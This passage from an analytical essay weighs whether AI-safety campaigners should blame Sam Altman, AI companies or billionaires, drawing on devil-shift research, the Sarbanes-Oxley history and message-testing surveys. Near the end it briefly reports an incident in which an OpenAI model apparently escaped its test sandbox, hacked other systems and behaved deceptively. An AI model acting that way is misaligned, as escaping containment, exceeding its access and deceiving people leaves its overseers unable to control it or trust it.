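Naming a villain may also change how campaigners see the person they name. Political scientists use the term "devil shift" for the tendency of political opponents to see each other as more malicious and more powerful than they are. Sabatier, Hunter and McLaughlin introduced the term in *The Devil Shift* (1987) and tested the idea on 200 people involved in land and water policy at Lake Tahoe, where two sides had been fighting since the mid-1960s. They argued that people remember defeats more vividly than victories, so the other side seems to win all the time, and that people find it hard to think well of both themselves and someone who opposes them.

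The Tahoe survey supported the idea about malice, while the results on power were mixed. Fischer, Ingold and colleagues (2015), in *Dealing with bad guys*, later measured both more exactly, using 212 interviews about nine Swiss policy disputes. Each measure subtracts an estimate of the truth from what opponents believe:

- Power is the share of an organization's opponents who called it very influential, minus the share of all interviewees who did. In a dispute over pensions, every opponent of the center-right Radical Democratic Party called it influential, against 87 percent of everyone, which gives a devil shift of 0.13.
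- "Evil" is how far opponents thought an organization's policy beliefs were from their own, minus how far apart the two were in their satisfaction with the outcome. On a scale from 0 to 1, the left put its distance from the same party at 0.89. The gap in satisfaction was 0.45, so the devil shift was 0.44.

In seven of the nine disputes, opponents significantly exaggerated their disagreement, by between 0.21 and 0.40 on average. They did not significantly exaggerate each other's power in any dispute, and in three they underestimated it.

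The word "evil" is too strong here, since the Swiss study measured distance between beliefs, not malice. Satisfaction is also a rough guide to belief. A socialist who thinks a pension law too stingy and an employer who thinks it too generous may be equally unhappy with it, and the method would count them as agreeing. Some of the measured exaggeration could therefore be real disagreement that the method missed.

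The theory predicts that people who misjudge their opponents will bargain badly. They will fight someone who might have settled, or put too much effort into one fight and too little into another. Sabatier and colleagues mention the Union general George McClellan, who refused to attack because he was convinced that Robert E. Lee had the larger army. Some evidence supports the prediction. Fischer and colleagues describe a study of local watershed partnerships in California and Washington in which participants trusted each other more where the devil shift was absent. At Lake Tahoe, the devil shift became less common after the two sides negotiated a management plan in 1987.

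It is less clear that talking to opponents reduces the devil shift. Nilsson, Sandström and Nohrstedt (2020), in *Beliefs, social identity, and the view of opponents*, followed members of Swedish committees where rival interest groups manage wolves, bears and other large predators together. Taking part did not reduce the devil shift between 2013 and 2017. In the German conflict over the Stuttgart 21 railway project, Vogeler and Bandelow (2018) found that the best predictor of how badly the two sides misjudged each other was how radical people's policy beliefs were. Campaigners who want to halt AI may therefore think the worst of Altman whether or not their leaflets name him.

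None of these studies tested personalized blame, and the opponents in them were mostly organizations. Two findings suggest that chief executives would be especially easy to misjudge. In the Swiss disputes, people misjudged powerful organizations more than weak ones. *The Devil Shift and Brokerage Roles*, a study by Gronow, Satoh and Ylä-Anttila of climate policy in Finland, Sweden, Germany and Japan, found that people overestimated an opponent who was connected to other opponents they had no contact with. Most campaigners know an AI company this way, through the chief executive who speaks for it.

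Campaigners who favor naming executives can argue that if opponents misjudge each other even in Switzerland, which is famous for consensus, being polite about Altman won't prevent it. Fischer and colleagues also note that parties and interest groups may overstate an enemy's power in order to keep their own members together, which is roughly what Alinsky recommended. And an executive who funds candidates to defeat safety rules is an enemy of regulation, so calling him one is not an example of the devil shift.

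An organizer who exaggerates for effect still has to know the accurate version, especially when the other side makes an offer. OpenAI has endorsed the annual audits in the FRONTIER Act. A campaigner can check the rest of the bill for clauses the company would still fight, but after a year of telling supporters that Altman is a villain, he may not think it worth the trouble.

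## The case for blaming companies and owners as a group

Campaigners who want to keep their anger can direct it at the AI companies, or at whoever currently owns and runs them, rather than at Sam Altman alone. Gamson's theory allows for targets like these. Blaming a group also weakens the argument that Altman's successor would do the same things, because the successor would be a target from the first day.

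### Who belongs in the group

Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that job losses, surveillance and data centers are "symptoms" of the unchecked power of billionaire investors and executives. He thinks people who fear extinction see the same problem from another angle. He also thinks the AI safety movement can never match the industry's money on its own and needs allies with other complaints. Blaming the same people gives a laid-off worker and a researcher who fears superintelligence a reason to attend the same protest.

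McCoy later helped found Irreplaceable, a group that blames "a handful of rich and powerful tech executives" in "a few rooms in Northern California". In its message to the public, it accuses them of openly admitting that they are building a doomsday machine and not caring as long as the money keeps coming. It tells potential recruits, more drily, that a few companies have great lobbying power and "incentives to race ahead", which is close to the argument that blames the race.

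Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, a democratic socialist, blames billionaires as a class and also names individuals. In his Wall Street Journal article *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, he objected to letting "a handful of billionaires" rush ahead without democratic consent, and named Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Larry Ellison. He attributed Congress's inaction to the more than $185 million the industry had spent to prevent regulation. *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class*, from his Senate office, adds Sam Altman and the investor Peter Thiel to the list.

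Neither list includes Dario Amodei, although Anthropic builds some of the most capable models. Both include Bezos and Ellison, whose companies matter to AI more as suppliers of money and computing power than as developers of models. Sanders chooses whom to name by wealth, and someone worried about losing control of AI would choose differently.

The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than fifty member organizations on four continents, prefers to blame companies. "A handful of corporations wants to decide your future," it writes on its website. Blaming billionaires would be awkward for the coalition because one of its founders is the businessman Frank McCourt, a former owner of the Los Angeles Dodgers, and its steering committee includes the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's billionaire founder, Pierre Omidyar.

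Many on the left already see AI this way. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* calls the issue "a fight about power, not progress". Garrison Lovely extends the argument to existential risk in *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin. He thinks nobody can manage that risk without taking on the industry's concentrated power.

### What campaigners gain

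A campaign that blames companies and owners as a group keeps its target when an executive resigns. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* aims for binding federal rules on "Big AI" by 1 January 2030. The group plans to recruit angry people in 2026, agree on a shared agenda with unions, parents and churches in 2027, press candidates in 2028, and demand a law from the new president and Congress in 2029. Any of today's chief executives could leave before 2030 without the group having to change its campaign materials.

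Blaming companies as a group also suits a campaign for rules that bind every company. A campaigner who attacks Altman still has to explain why Google needs an auditor. The organizations that signed the ARI letter avoided this problem by writing that tech companies "cannot be allowed to set their own rules". The same letter praised American AI labs as world leaders in innovation, which would have sounded odd alongside a personal attack on an executive.

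Blaming owners fits safety regulation less well than blaming companies does. The FRONTIER Act would require audits of a large developer whether a billionaire or a pension fund owned it. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have instead introduced a bill to halt new data centers until strong national safeguards are in place. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders’s New, Necessary, Bold Act* gave the bill little chance of passing and described him as trying mainly to start a conversation. In June 2026, Fortune carried a report that he had met privately with Altman for an hour to discuss public ownership of AI, which follows much more naturally from blaming owners than annual audits do.

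The main advantage of blaming companies and owners as a group is that it can appeal to both left and right, even though their complaints differ. Curi (2026) reports in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* that the Future of Life Institute organized a "Pro-Human Assembly" for September 2026 with both Sanders and Steve Bannon on the program. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, were also due to speak. Bannon told Curi that "the Oligarchs" had lied about the dangers and put the nation in jeopardy. Sanders also calls them oligarchs, but he usually complains that they will take people's jobs and keep the profits.

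They may agree on little more than the word. Humans First once had McCoy to organize the left, but he now describes Irreplaceable as its successor, and Humans First has carried on without him. Gold (2026) reports in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* that by October 2026 it was a conservative-led group with an "America First AI Policy". Irreplaceable wants ordinary Americans to have "a stake" in an economy that Big AI doesn't dominate. The split doesn't refute McCoy's strategy, because people on both sides could still vote for the same safety audit, but opposing Big AI evidently didn't give the two groups a common platform.

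### Too vague, or too partisan

Those who agree with Alinsky will say that a group is harder to hate than a person, and that its members can all blame each other. People who blame groups seem to partly agree, since Sanders rarely talks about "billionaires" for long without naming some. But in the Wall Street Journal, he presents Musk as a billionaire building AI for money and power, then a few paragraphs later cites Musk's support for the 2023 pause letter as a reason to worry, which could leave readers unsure whether to trust Musk.

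Billionaires as a class also can't make concessions, because nobody can sign an agreement for all of them. A company can sign one, as Alinsky's landlord could, which is a good reason to prefer companies as the target. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, also spoke at the Assembly. She cited her union's agreement with Microsoft to keep students' data out of AI training as the kind of solution that is appearing while Congress does nothing.

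Blaming a group doesn't keep its members safe either. Transformer reports that police arrested a man for the attack on Altman's home and found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. That doesn't show that anyone's rhetoric caused the attack, but someone angry at a group can still look up where its members live.

People who would rather blame no one worry instead that "billionaires" sounds like a Democratic word. Sanders called out Bezos and Musk over taxes in April 2026 (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders calls out Bezos, Musk, Bloomberg, and Buffett*). A conservative who dislikes wealth taxes will recognize the target and may assume the rest of the Democratic agenda comes with it. Democratic strategists think the backlash against Big Tech is ideal for their party, although its leaders have been slow to take it up (Winsor, 2026, *‘Smart Republicans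 Are Terrified’*). If the leaders do, the message could become a partisan cue, a sign of which party a proposal belongs to.

The messengers can give the same signal. McCoy says that the fight "is not left versus right. It's bottom versus top." But his website lists the first impeachment of Donald Trump among his victories, and Irreplaceable collects donations through ActBlue, the platform that Democratic candidates use. Conservative critics look for such connections, as Curtis (2026) did in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*, published on the conservative site Townhall. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* instead accuses effective altruists of setting up Humans First as a fake grassroots movement to infiltrate the right. Both attacks are about who is behind the campaign, so a more neutral word than "billionaires" wouldn't have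 prevented them.

Some groups have chosen to hold companies responsible. Humans in Control, which describes itself as cross-partisan and wants to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 election, says that "companies and governments" should be responsible for harm. The conservative Institute for Family Studies signed the ARI letter, which complained about companies. It also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and Progressive Democrats of America. *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), a Future of Life Institute poll of 1,004 likely voters, found that more than eight in ten wanted to hold AI companies accountable for harm. That share is probably inflated, because respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements that an advocacy group had commissioned. The poll also didn't compare blaming companies with blaming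 billionaires. A British study has tested how voters respond to messages that blame billionaires.

Sanders has some evidence that his audience is wider than his party. He cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 55 percent of Americans, including a majority of Republicans, said AI would do more harm than good. But Republicans who fear AI do not necessarily blame billionaires for it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, cite polling in which 60 percent of the electorate, and 65 percent of swing voters, believed AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. Bannon's charge that the oligarchs lied will puzzle those voters. Irreplaceable's charge that executives admit the danger and go ahead regardless would make more sense to them.

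### Sarbanes-Oxley: from culprits to an office

Another way to blame someone, whoever he is, is to attach a duty to his job. The US Congress did this in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after a year of public fury at particular executives.

Enron, a Houston energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships, some of which its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran. Thousands of employees lost their jobs and much of their retirement savings. Jeffrey Skilling, who had resigned as chief executive that August, told Congress he had thought the company was sound when he left. Kenneth Lay, the chairman, refused to testify, so senators took turns denouncing him to his face. Peter Fitzgerald, a Republican, compared him unfavorably to a carnival barker.

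This blame was aimed directly at individuals, but it didn't produce a strong law by itself. In April 2002 the House passed a fairly mild bill by 334 votes to 90. A tougher bill, drafted by Senator Paul Sarbanes, passed the Senate Banking Committee by 17 to 4 on 18 June. A week later the telephone company WorldCom disclosed that it had disguised $3.8 billion of ordinary expenses as investments. The Senate passed the Sarbanes bill 97–0 on 15 July. On 25 July both chambers approved the final version, by 423 to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate, and President George W. Bush signed it on 30 July.

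By then Skilling, Lay and WorldCom's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had all lost or given up their jobs. The public stayed angry after they left, largely because WorldCom had shown that Enron wasn't the only corrupt company. Anger at a single executive might have faded once he was gone. The anger at these executives made it very uncomfortable to vote against the bill, but it wasn't the only reason for the votes. The stock market was also falling, and congressional elections were four months away.

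The Act doesn't single out any of them. Section 302 requires whoever is the chief executive, and whoever is the chief financial officer, to sign a certificate with each annual and quarterly report. They certify that:

- they have reviewed the report, and as far as they know it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission
- the financial statements fairly present the company's condition
- they are responsible for the company's internal controls, the procedures that are supposed to catch errors and fraud, and have checked whether they work
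- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls, and about any fraud by managers.

Under the third item, an executive can't protect himself by staying ignorant, because finding out is part of his job. Section 906 adds criminal penalties of up to $1 million and ten years in prison for knowingly certifying a false report, and up to $5 million and twenty years for doing so willfully.

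Enforcement has been weaker than those numbers suggest. Prosecutors first charged a chief executive with false certification in 2003, when they indicted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals that had overstated its earnings by billions of dollars. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but an Alabama jury acquitted Scrushy of every charge in 2005. Juries convicted Skilling, Lay and Ebbers, but under older fraud laws, because their conduct came before the Act. Criminal cases over certification have been rare since. Prosecutors who can prove that an executive knew about a fraud can usually charge him with the fraud itself.

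Section 304, a less famous part of the Act, comes closer to making the office itself responsible. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and the finance chief must give back their bonuses and their profits from selling company stock in the year after the false report. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the rule, sued Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, in 2009 without accusing him of any part in the company's fraud. In 2011, he agreed to return $2.8 million. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that the misconduct need not be the executive's own.

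The law has lasted. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down job protections for members of the auditor oversight board the Act had created, but left the rest of the Act in place. Congress permanently exempted small companies from the costly outside audit of internal controls that year, and in 2012 it gave newly listed companies a reprieve of up to five years. In 2025 the House voted to abolish the board and transfer its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the provision violated the Senate's budget rules. Congress has eased the expensive requirements and left the certificate alone, probably because signing it costs an honest company little.

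In the debate over AI, campaigners who name executives can cite this history to argue that senators needed someone like Kenneth Lay to denounce. Those who prefer to blame companies and owners as a group can answer that the resulting law bound thousands of companies whose chief executives had done nothing wrong, and that it still binds their successors. The two methods worked in sequence, and the Sarbanes bill had already left committee when WorldCom's disclosure made it urgent.

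An AI version would need something definite for executives to certify. Accountants had agreed rules for what counts as a false profit figure long before 2002, but there is no agreed test of whether a frontier model is safe, so a chief executive's signed statement that a model is safe would mean little. The executive could reasonably certify that the company had followed its published safety plan, reported every critical incident it knew of and hidden nothing from its auditors. Regulators could check that certification against the audits and incident reports in the FRONTIER Act. Facebook's 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission placed a similar duty on Mark Zuckerberg for privacy.

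## Does naming a person change what people think of the rule? Surveys and message tests

Nobody can tell how many votes for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act came from public fury at Kenneth Lay, because Congress was under other pressures too. An experiment can isolate the effect of blame by giving some people a message with a culprit and others the same message without one, then asking both groups what they think of the rule. Psychologists have run experiments like this on punishment, and political scientists have run some that come close on climate policy. Research firms have also tested messages about AI, but they changed several parts of the message at once.

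### Punishing a known culprit

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people care more about one particular person in danger than about an anonymous "statistical" life. Small and Loewenstein's *The Devil You Know* (2005) tested whether people also react more strongly to a particular wrongdoer than to an anonymous one. Players in a game could put money into a common pot, which benefited everyone, or keep it and profit from other people's contributions. Those who contributed could then spend some of their own money to reduce the winnings of someone who hadn't.

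Study participants punished an identified cheat more harshly than an unidentified one, even though the identification told them nothing meaningful about him. Their self-reported anger accounted for the difference. This identifiable wrongdoer effect is the best psychological evidence for Alinsky's claim that people need a person to be angry with.

The game differs from a campaign in several ways. The players had lost money to the person they were punishing. They faced either one unknown person or one known person, while an AI campaigner chooses whether to blame a person, a company or the AI race. Taking money from a cheat is also very different from supporting a law that binds a whole industry.

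Later research has made the effect look less reliable. Blanke and Twardawski, in *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*, describe several studies in which identifying the offender helped him:

- Baron and Ritov (2009) expected people to punish identified offenders more, but found that they wanted to punish them less.
- Lewinsohn-Zamir and colleagues (2017) found people more lenient toward identified offenders in minor cases, such as littering in a park or breaking a contract.
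- Barak-Corren and Lewinsohn-Zamir (2019) studied accusations of sexual harassment. People thought better of an identified man and were less willing to support disciplinary action or criminal charges.
- Kogut (2011) asked some people to imagine themselves as the victim, and they were harsher on an identified offender. Those who imagined themselves as the offender were more lenient, and so were people in a second study who took neither side.

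Blanke and Twardawski think the difference between victims and bystanders explains the pattern. They propose that victims are already angry and a concrete offender makes them angrier, while bystanders who learn something about the offender begin to consider his reasons and may sympathize with him. This is still a hypothesis, and their paper is the plan for an experiment. Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviews studies before researchers collect the data, accepted the plan in principle in 2024.

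If they are right, the effect of naming Sam Altman depends on whether listeners feel he has wronged them, as an illustrator who has lost clients to image generators might. Most people who hear about a future catastrophe haven't suffered one, so they would probably judge Altman as bystanders, and learning more about him could make him seem more human. Campaigners could reply that a threat of extinction makes everyone a victim, but that would persuade only listeners who already believe in the threat.

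Schelling's original effect, that people help more when a victim is identified, is also in doubt. Blanke and Twardawski cite a re-analysis by Maier and colleagues (2024), who found signs that journals had favored positive results and strong evidence that identifying a victim makes no difference, on average, to how much people help. This is a reason for campaigners not to treat the version about wrongdoers as settled.

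### One case or the wider picture

Shanto Iyengar's experiments with television news, which Gamson relied on, gave different results for different issues. *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991) reports that viewers of a "thematic" report about poverty in general tended to hold society and the government responsible, while viewers of an "episodic" report about one poor person were more likely to blame poor people for their own situation. The format made much less difference for unemployment, which viewers mostly attributed to wider conditions either way.

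Iyengar's poverty stories featured the people who were suffering, so blaming them meant holding the powerful less responsible. A story about Altman features a powerful man whom campaigners want viewers to blame. Iyengar's results are therefore only a loose guide to whether blaming Altman would lead viewers to hold Congress less responsible.

Research on inequality gives a more direct reason to blame groups instead. *People are more tolerant of inequality when it is expressed in terms of individuals...* (2021) describes eight studies with 2,800 participants, who rated an unequal distribution of money as fairer when they saw one successful individual at the top than when they saw a group. The researchers attribute this to people assuming that an individual has earned his wealth, which weakens their support for redistribution. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society,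 suggests that people who dislike "the 1%" may also imagine its members as especially bad, so any real member seems better by comparison.

On this evidence, "tech billionaires" should win more support for a rule than "Sam Altman" would. But the researchers showed people a successful person, while a campaign leaflet would accuse the executive of something. The accusation might cancel the assumption that he deserves his wealth. Campaigners who name an executive therefore need to explain what he did, since his wealth alone may count in his favor.

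### Blame and support for climate rules

People who support a rule have to trust someone to make and enforce it, so angry messages could backfire by making them distrust everyone in power. *Political populism, responsiveness, and public support for climate mitigation* (2020) reports an experiment on this question, using an Ipsos survey of 3,000 Americans from February 2018. The researchers randomly divided respondents into five groups. One group read no message. The others read that political elites either looked after themselves and ignored ordinary people, or cared what ordinary people wanted. Half of these messages were about climate policy and half about politics in general. Everyone then said how worried they were about climate change, whether they would put climate action ahead of jobs and growth, and what costs they would accept.

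The attacks on elites had no consistent effect, although the researchers had expected them to reduce support because the same elites would be in charge of the policy. People who read that elites were ignoring them on climate became slightly more willing to pay. Only the message that elites were listening to people on climate raised all three measures, by 0.1 to 0.15 standard deviations, which is a small change.

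The experiment found no harm from blame, which is somewhat reassuring for supporters of personalized blame. But the elites in the messages were politicians, and none were named. The researchers distinguish blaming people's intentions from blaming their circumstances, but they tested only messages about intentions, so the experiment has no equivalent of blaming the AI race. With roughly 600 people in each group, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.15 standard deviations or larger, so it could easily have missed a weak effect of blame. The researchers also warn that reading one short text is a poor imitation of a political campaign.

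They also measured how populist people already were, meaning how much they saw politics as a struggle between good people and a corrupt elite. Populist Democrats supported climate policy more than other Democrats did, and populist Republicans opposed it more than other Republicans did. Hostility to elites went along with stronger party loyalties, so it may not unite the parties behind AI rules.

The target's relation to the rule may matter more than how much people dislike him. Menon, Nissen and Osgood's *Climate Regulation's Effects on Businesses and Public Support for Climate Action* reports a February 2023 YouGov survey of 2,000 Americans on which companies would find it easiest and hardest to comply with climate rules. About a fifth thought large companies would find it easiest, and a fifth thought small and medium-sized ones would find it hardest. People who expected small firms to struggle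 most supported the rules less than people who expected heavy polluters to struggle most. The gap was 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.40 after adjusting for party, ideology and other differences.

In an experiment with a second sample of 2,000, the researchers told 800 people that new rules would cost small and medium-sized companies most, that some small businesses might shut down, and that large companies would suffer less. They told another 800 that the rules would cost heavy polluters most, that some might shut down, and that light polluters would suffer less. The remaining 400 read nothing. Support for regulation was 0.48 points lower in the company-size group than in the polluter group (95 percent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.67). Judging from the width of that interval, the effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly twice the size of the best result in the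 Ipsos experiment.

Compared with the 400 people who read nothing, those who read that heavy polluters would pay were only slightly more supportive, and the difference could have been chance. Those who read that large companies would get off lightly were a good deal less supportive.

Menon and colleagues found a much larger drop among people who felt cold toward oil and gas companies (0.74 points) than among those who felt warm toward them (0.17). They conclude that left-wing attacks on big business may damage support for climate action, because many people already suspect that big business can handle the rules. That worry is reasonable, but the experiment can't fully support it, because the text mentioned small businesses closing and readers may have reacted as much out of sympathy for them as from dislike of large firms.

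OpenAI's endorsement of parts of the FRONTIER Act creates this problem for AI regulation. If a campaign spends a year persuading people that Altman is dangerous, an opponent of the bill can point out that Altman's company supports the audits. Listeners who believed the campaign might then conclude that the bill is a favor to him. The campaign would have a good answer, since the bill's heaviest duties fall on the largest developers. But it would have to keep repeating that answer, and a campaign that had never made Altman the issue would need it less.

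### Billionaires and Elon Musk in Britain

The largest AI study here is British. *UK Compass* is a survey by the research firms Diffusion and CPS Insights, for which YouGov collected answers from 2,911 adults between 27 November and 19 December 2025. After weighting, the effective sample was 2,774, with a margin of error of 2.7 points either way. One question asked people to choose between reining in "the unchecked power of billionaires" and supporting business and engineers to drive growth. They chose to rein in billionaires by 63.5 percent to 27.1, and voters for different parties answered like this:

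| Party people meant to vote for | Support business | Rein in billionaires | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Reform UK | 34% | 55% | 11% |
| Labour | 31% | 62% | 7% |
| Green | 6% | 90% | 4% |

The Greens are a left-wing party and Reform UK is a right-wing populist one, so agreement between them is unusual. Diffusion calls this the only frame it tested that brings the two together, and recommends that campaigners build cross-party alliances on it. The Reform figure is less certain than the others because it comes from about 640 people, or 23 percent of the sample, which gives a margin of error of at least four points. Reform voters clearly preferred reining in billionaires, but perhaps not by an outright majority.

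A bigger problem is that neither option mentions AI or a law. Someone could choose to rein in billionaires because they want higher taxes on the rich. No respondent saw the same question with "AI companies" in place of "billionaires", so the result can't show that billionaires make a better target than companies. In the same survey, 78 percent favored giving the government power to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems, which is much closer to what AI safety campaigners want. That is about 14 points more than wanted to rein in billionaires. The two questions offered different alternatives, so the gap isn't a fair measure of how naming a villain affects support, but campaigners can evidently get very high agreement by just asking for audits.

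Named individuals divide people more than billionaires as a group do. In the same survey, 44 percent of Reform voters had a favorable view of Elon Musk, against 3 percent of Green voters. Diffusion concludes that Musk is a marker of political identity, and that people will judge an AI campaigner's politics by whether the campaigner attacks or embraces him. Researchers have also studied this kind of partisan cue with the label "Green New Deal". The effect suggests that Sanders takes a risk every time he names Musk first in a list of billionaires, because the word "billionaires" may attract right-wing voters whom Musk's name then puts off.

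The figures measure opinions of Musk, not reactions to a message that blames him. They are also unlikely to apply to Sam Altman or Dario Amodei, neither of whom has run a government program for Donald Trump. Naming either would probably be less divisive, but it might mean less to people who don't follow the industry.

A small change in wording also changed opinions of a target in *UK Compass*. "AI technology companies" had a net favorability (the share with a favorable view minus the share with an unfavorable one) of −24, while "US AI technology companies" scored −33. The researchers also asked about regulation twice, the second time after telling people how favorably the public saw AI companies, and support rose in almost every group. This is only weak evidence that dislike of companies turns into support for rules, because everybody got the information, leaving no comparison group, and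 answering a long questionnaire about the dangers of AI may itself have increased support.

The part of the survey closest to a proper test is about foreign countries. The researchers randomly divided the sample into three groups and asked how important it was for Britain to develop its own AI. Of those asked the plain question, 53 percent said it was very or extremely important. The share was 63 percent when the question added "rather than relying on technologies from the United States" and 55 percent when it added "before China does". Because only a few words differed, the mention of the United States must have caused most of the 10-point rise. However, naming a rival country or one Britain depends on isn't quite the same as blaming someone, and the question was about building British AI, not safety.

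The researchers then broke the results down by party and reported that naming the wrong country could backfire. Among people who had voted Green in 2024, mentioning China lowered the figure by 8 points. But only about 6 percent of the sample had voted Green, or roughly 55 people in each group, and with groups that small a difference has to be nearly 20 points to be clearly more than chance. Any test of whether naming Altman works differently on Republicans and Democrats will run into the same problem.

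### What a dial can measure

In a dial test, people listen to a message and move a slider as they go, so that researchers can see which phrases they like. Everyone in the British survey heard five messages about AI policy, in random order. The slider ran from 0 to 100, started at 50, and had to move at least once every two seconds. Diffusion gives overall scores for four of the messages that show the problem with drawing lessons about blame:

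| Message | Who is to blame | What should happen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | US tech firms led by billionaires | AI companies must ask permission and pay for people's work | 75.4 |
| Independent regulator | Nobody | A regulator can test, audit and switch off unsafe systems | 72.7 |
| Workers | Global corporations | Workers and unions get a say in how companies use AI | 72.2 |
| Innovation and growth | Nobody | Flexible rules that favor innovation | 67.1 |

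Diffusion concludes that the strongest messages name who is responsible, what harm they do and what should be done about it. The top-scoring message names a culprit and the lowest-scoring one doesn't, but they also differ in subject and remedy. The top message is about artists who aren't getting paid and asks for strict rules, while the bottom one is about innovation and economic growth and asks for light rules. In a country where 85 percent of people want stronger AI laws, the innovation message would probably have come last whoever it blamed. Because topic, remedy and culprit are confounded, the comparison can't show which one affected the scores.

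The regulator message is a problem for Diffusion's conclusion because it blames nobody and still beat the workers message, which blames global corporations. Diffusion explains this by counting the regulator as a named actor. That is a fair point about clear writing, since listeners like to know who will do what, but it isn't evidence for naming a villain. None of the messages named an individual, so none tested personalized blame.

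Diffusion describes the scores in one place as averages from the live dial and in another as ratings people gave after listening, and it also reports a total of 70.4 for the regulator. Differences of two or three points therefore mean little. All the scores measure how persuasive people found a message, not whether it changed their minds about the policy.

In the second-by-second results, the average rating jumped 11.6 points in eight seconds when the copyright message called the companies' behavior robbery, the steepest climb in the test. When the workers message said that global corporations wanted to replace British workers and pocket the profits, two of the six types of voter that Diffusion identifies turned their dials down to 48.9 and 47.5, just below neutral. Diffusion thinks naming a villain worked as intended, because people were showing their dislike of the corporations' plans.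 That may be so, but listeners who disliked the accusation would also have turned their dials down. If both a rise and a fall count in favor of naming a culprit, campaigners can't use the dial results to decide whether to name one.

The regulator message is easier to interpret because all six types of voter raised their scores by 11 to 18 points during the twelve seconds when the speaker explained what the regulator could do. They seem to have been responding to the remedy itself.

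A fifth message, about keeping AI under human control and preventing "runaway risks", is the closest to what AI safety groups usually say. It scored lowest of the five both after ten seconds (53.9) and at the end (66.1). People warmed to it when they had time to think, and the most anxious type of voter eventually gave it 77. In the focus groups that followed in April 2026, some participants didn't believe in the danger, and one thought somebody could always pull the plug, an objection that blaming Altman would not have answered.

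Those focus groups did produce some support for Gamson. Diffusion asked 48 people why AI mattered to them, and kept asking why until they arrived at some basic value. People who began with "the rich and powerful" tended to think that institutions could still act. People who began with AI itself, or with robots, more often ended in dread and resignation. Gamson would predict this, since he thought that abstract causes teach people to accept their troubles. But only 13 of the 48 clearly thought action was possible and only nine had clearly given up, with the rest somewhere between, and one researcher did the classifying. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already believe that politics can work may be more inclined to look for a culprit.

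Diffusion's advice to campaigners is more restrained than its slogan, "values, villain, vision". It recommends that politicians talk mostly about British control and the public interest, and save "US tech billionaires" for turning mild agreement into active support. That is a sensible guess about when anger is useful, but it goes beyond what the dial tests measured.

### Executives as witnesses

Campaigners sometimes quote AI executives without blaming them, to show that the danger is real. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an American test of this tactic. The research firm held two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first-round script used warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe.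 Liberals found this fairly convincing, and conservatives did not.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men with a real event, the Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face hosts AI models for other people to use. An OpenAI model had escaped from its "sandbox", the closed environment where OpenAI was testing it, and had hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of this, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a large persuasive effect and that people stopped treating the dangers as far-fetched.

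This is a good reason to lead with an incident, but weak evidence about naming executives. Engagious published no scores and no numbers of participants. It also rewrote other parts of the script between the rounds, such as dropping a claim that AI is making people dumber and adding an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. And the script cited the three executives' warnings rather than blaming them. Conservatives who don't trust Altman's warnings might be quite willing to blame him, perhaps more so than people who admire his honesty.

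The result also seems at odds with the polling that Hashim and colleagues cited, in which 60 percent of the electorate believed AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. People can believe an executive's warning without finding it persuasive in a speech, and the small conservative groups may have been unusual. A campaigner who wants to quote executives to a right-wing audience would do well to test the quotation first.

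The new script still placed some blame on companies, since it introduced the regulations by saying that the leading companies weren't taking safety seriously, and the incident it described involved an OpenAI model. So the more successful version blamed a company and used a concrete event as evidence, which is close to what Diffusion recommends. It's impossible to say whether the company or the event made the script more successful, though the participants' horror suggests it was the event.

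Whether or not they worried about catastrophe, participants in the first round also supported six specific policies, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that the rules would work, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators. In Britain, 85 percent of people want stronger laws, but 80 percent distrust the government's ability to control AI. Together with the Ipsos experiment, this suggests that many listeners who already agree with the rule need convincing that somebody competent will enforce it, and anger at an executive doesn't help with that.

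### How large a proper test would be

None of these studies measured support for a rule after showing people messages that were identical except for whether they blamed a person, a company or no one. A simple experiment could do this. One group would read that Sam Altman is putting the public at risk and that Congress should require safety audits. Another would read the same message about OpenAI, and a third would read only the demand for audits. Everyone would then say whether they supported the audits.

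The difficulty is the number of people. Suppose that half of those who read only the demand support audits, and that naming Altman raises this to 53 percent. The usual standard is to allow a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and to have an 80 percent chance of detecting one that is. Those two choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the size of each group:

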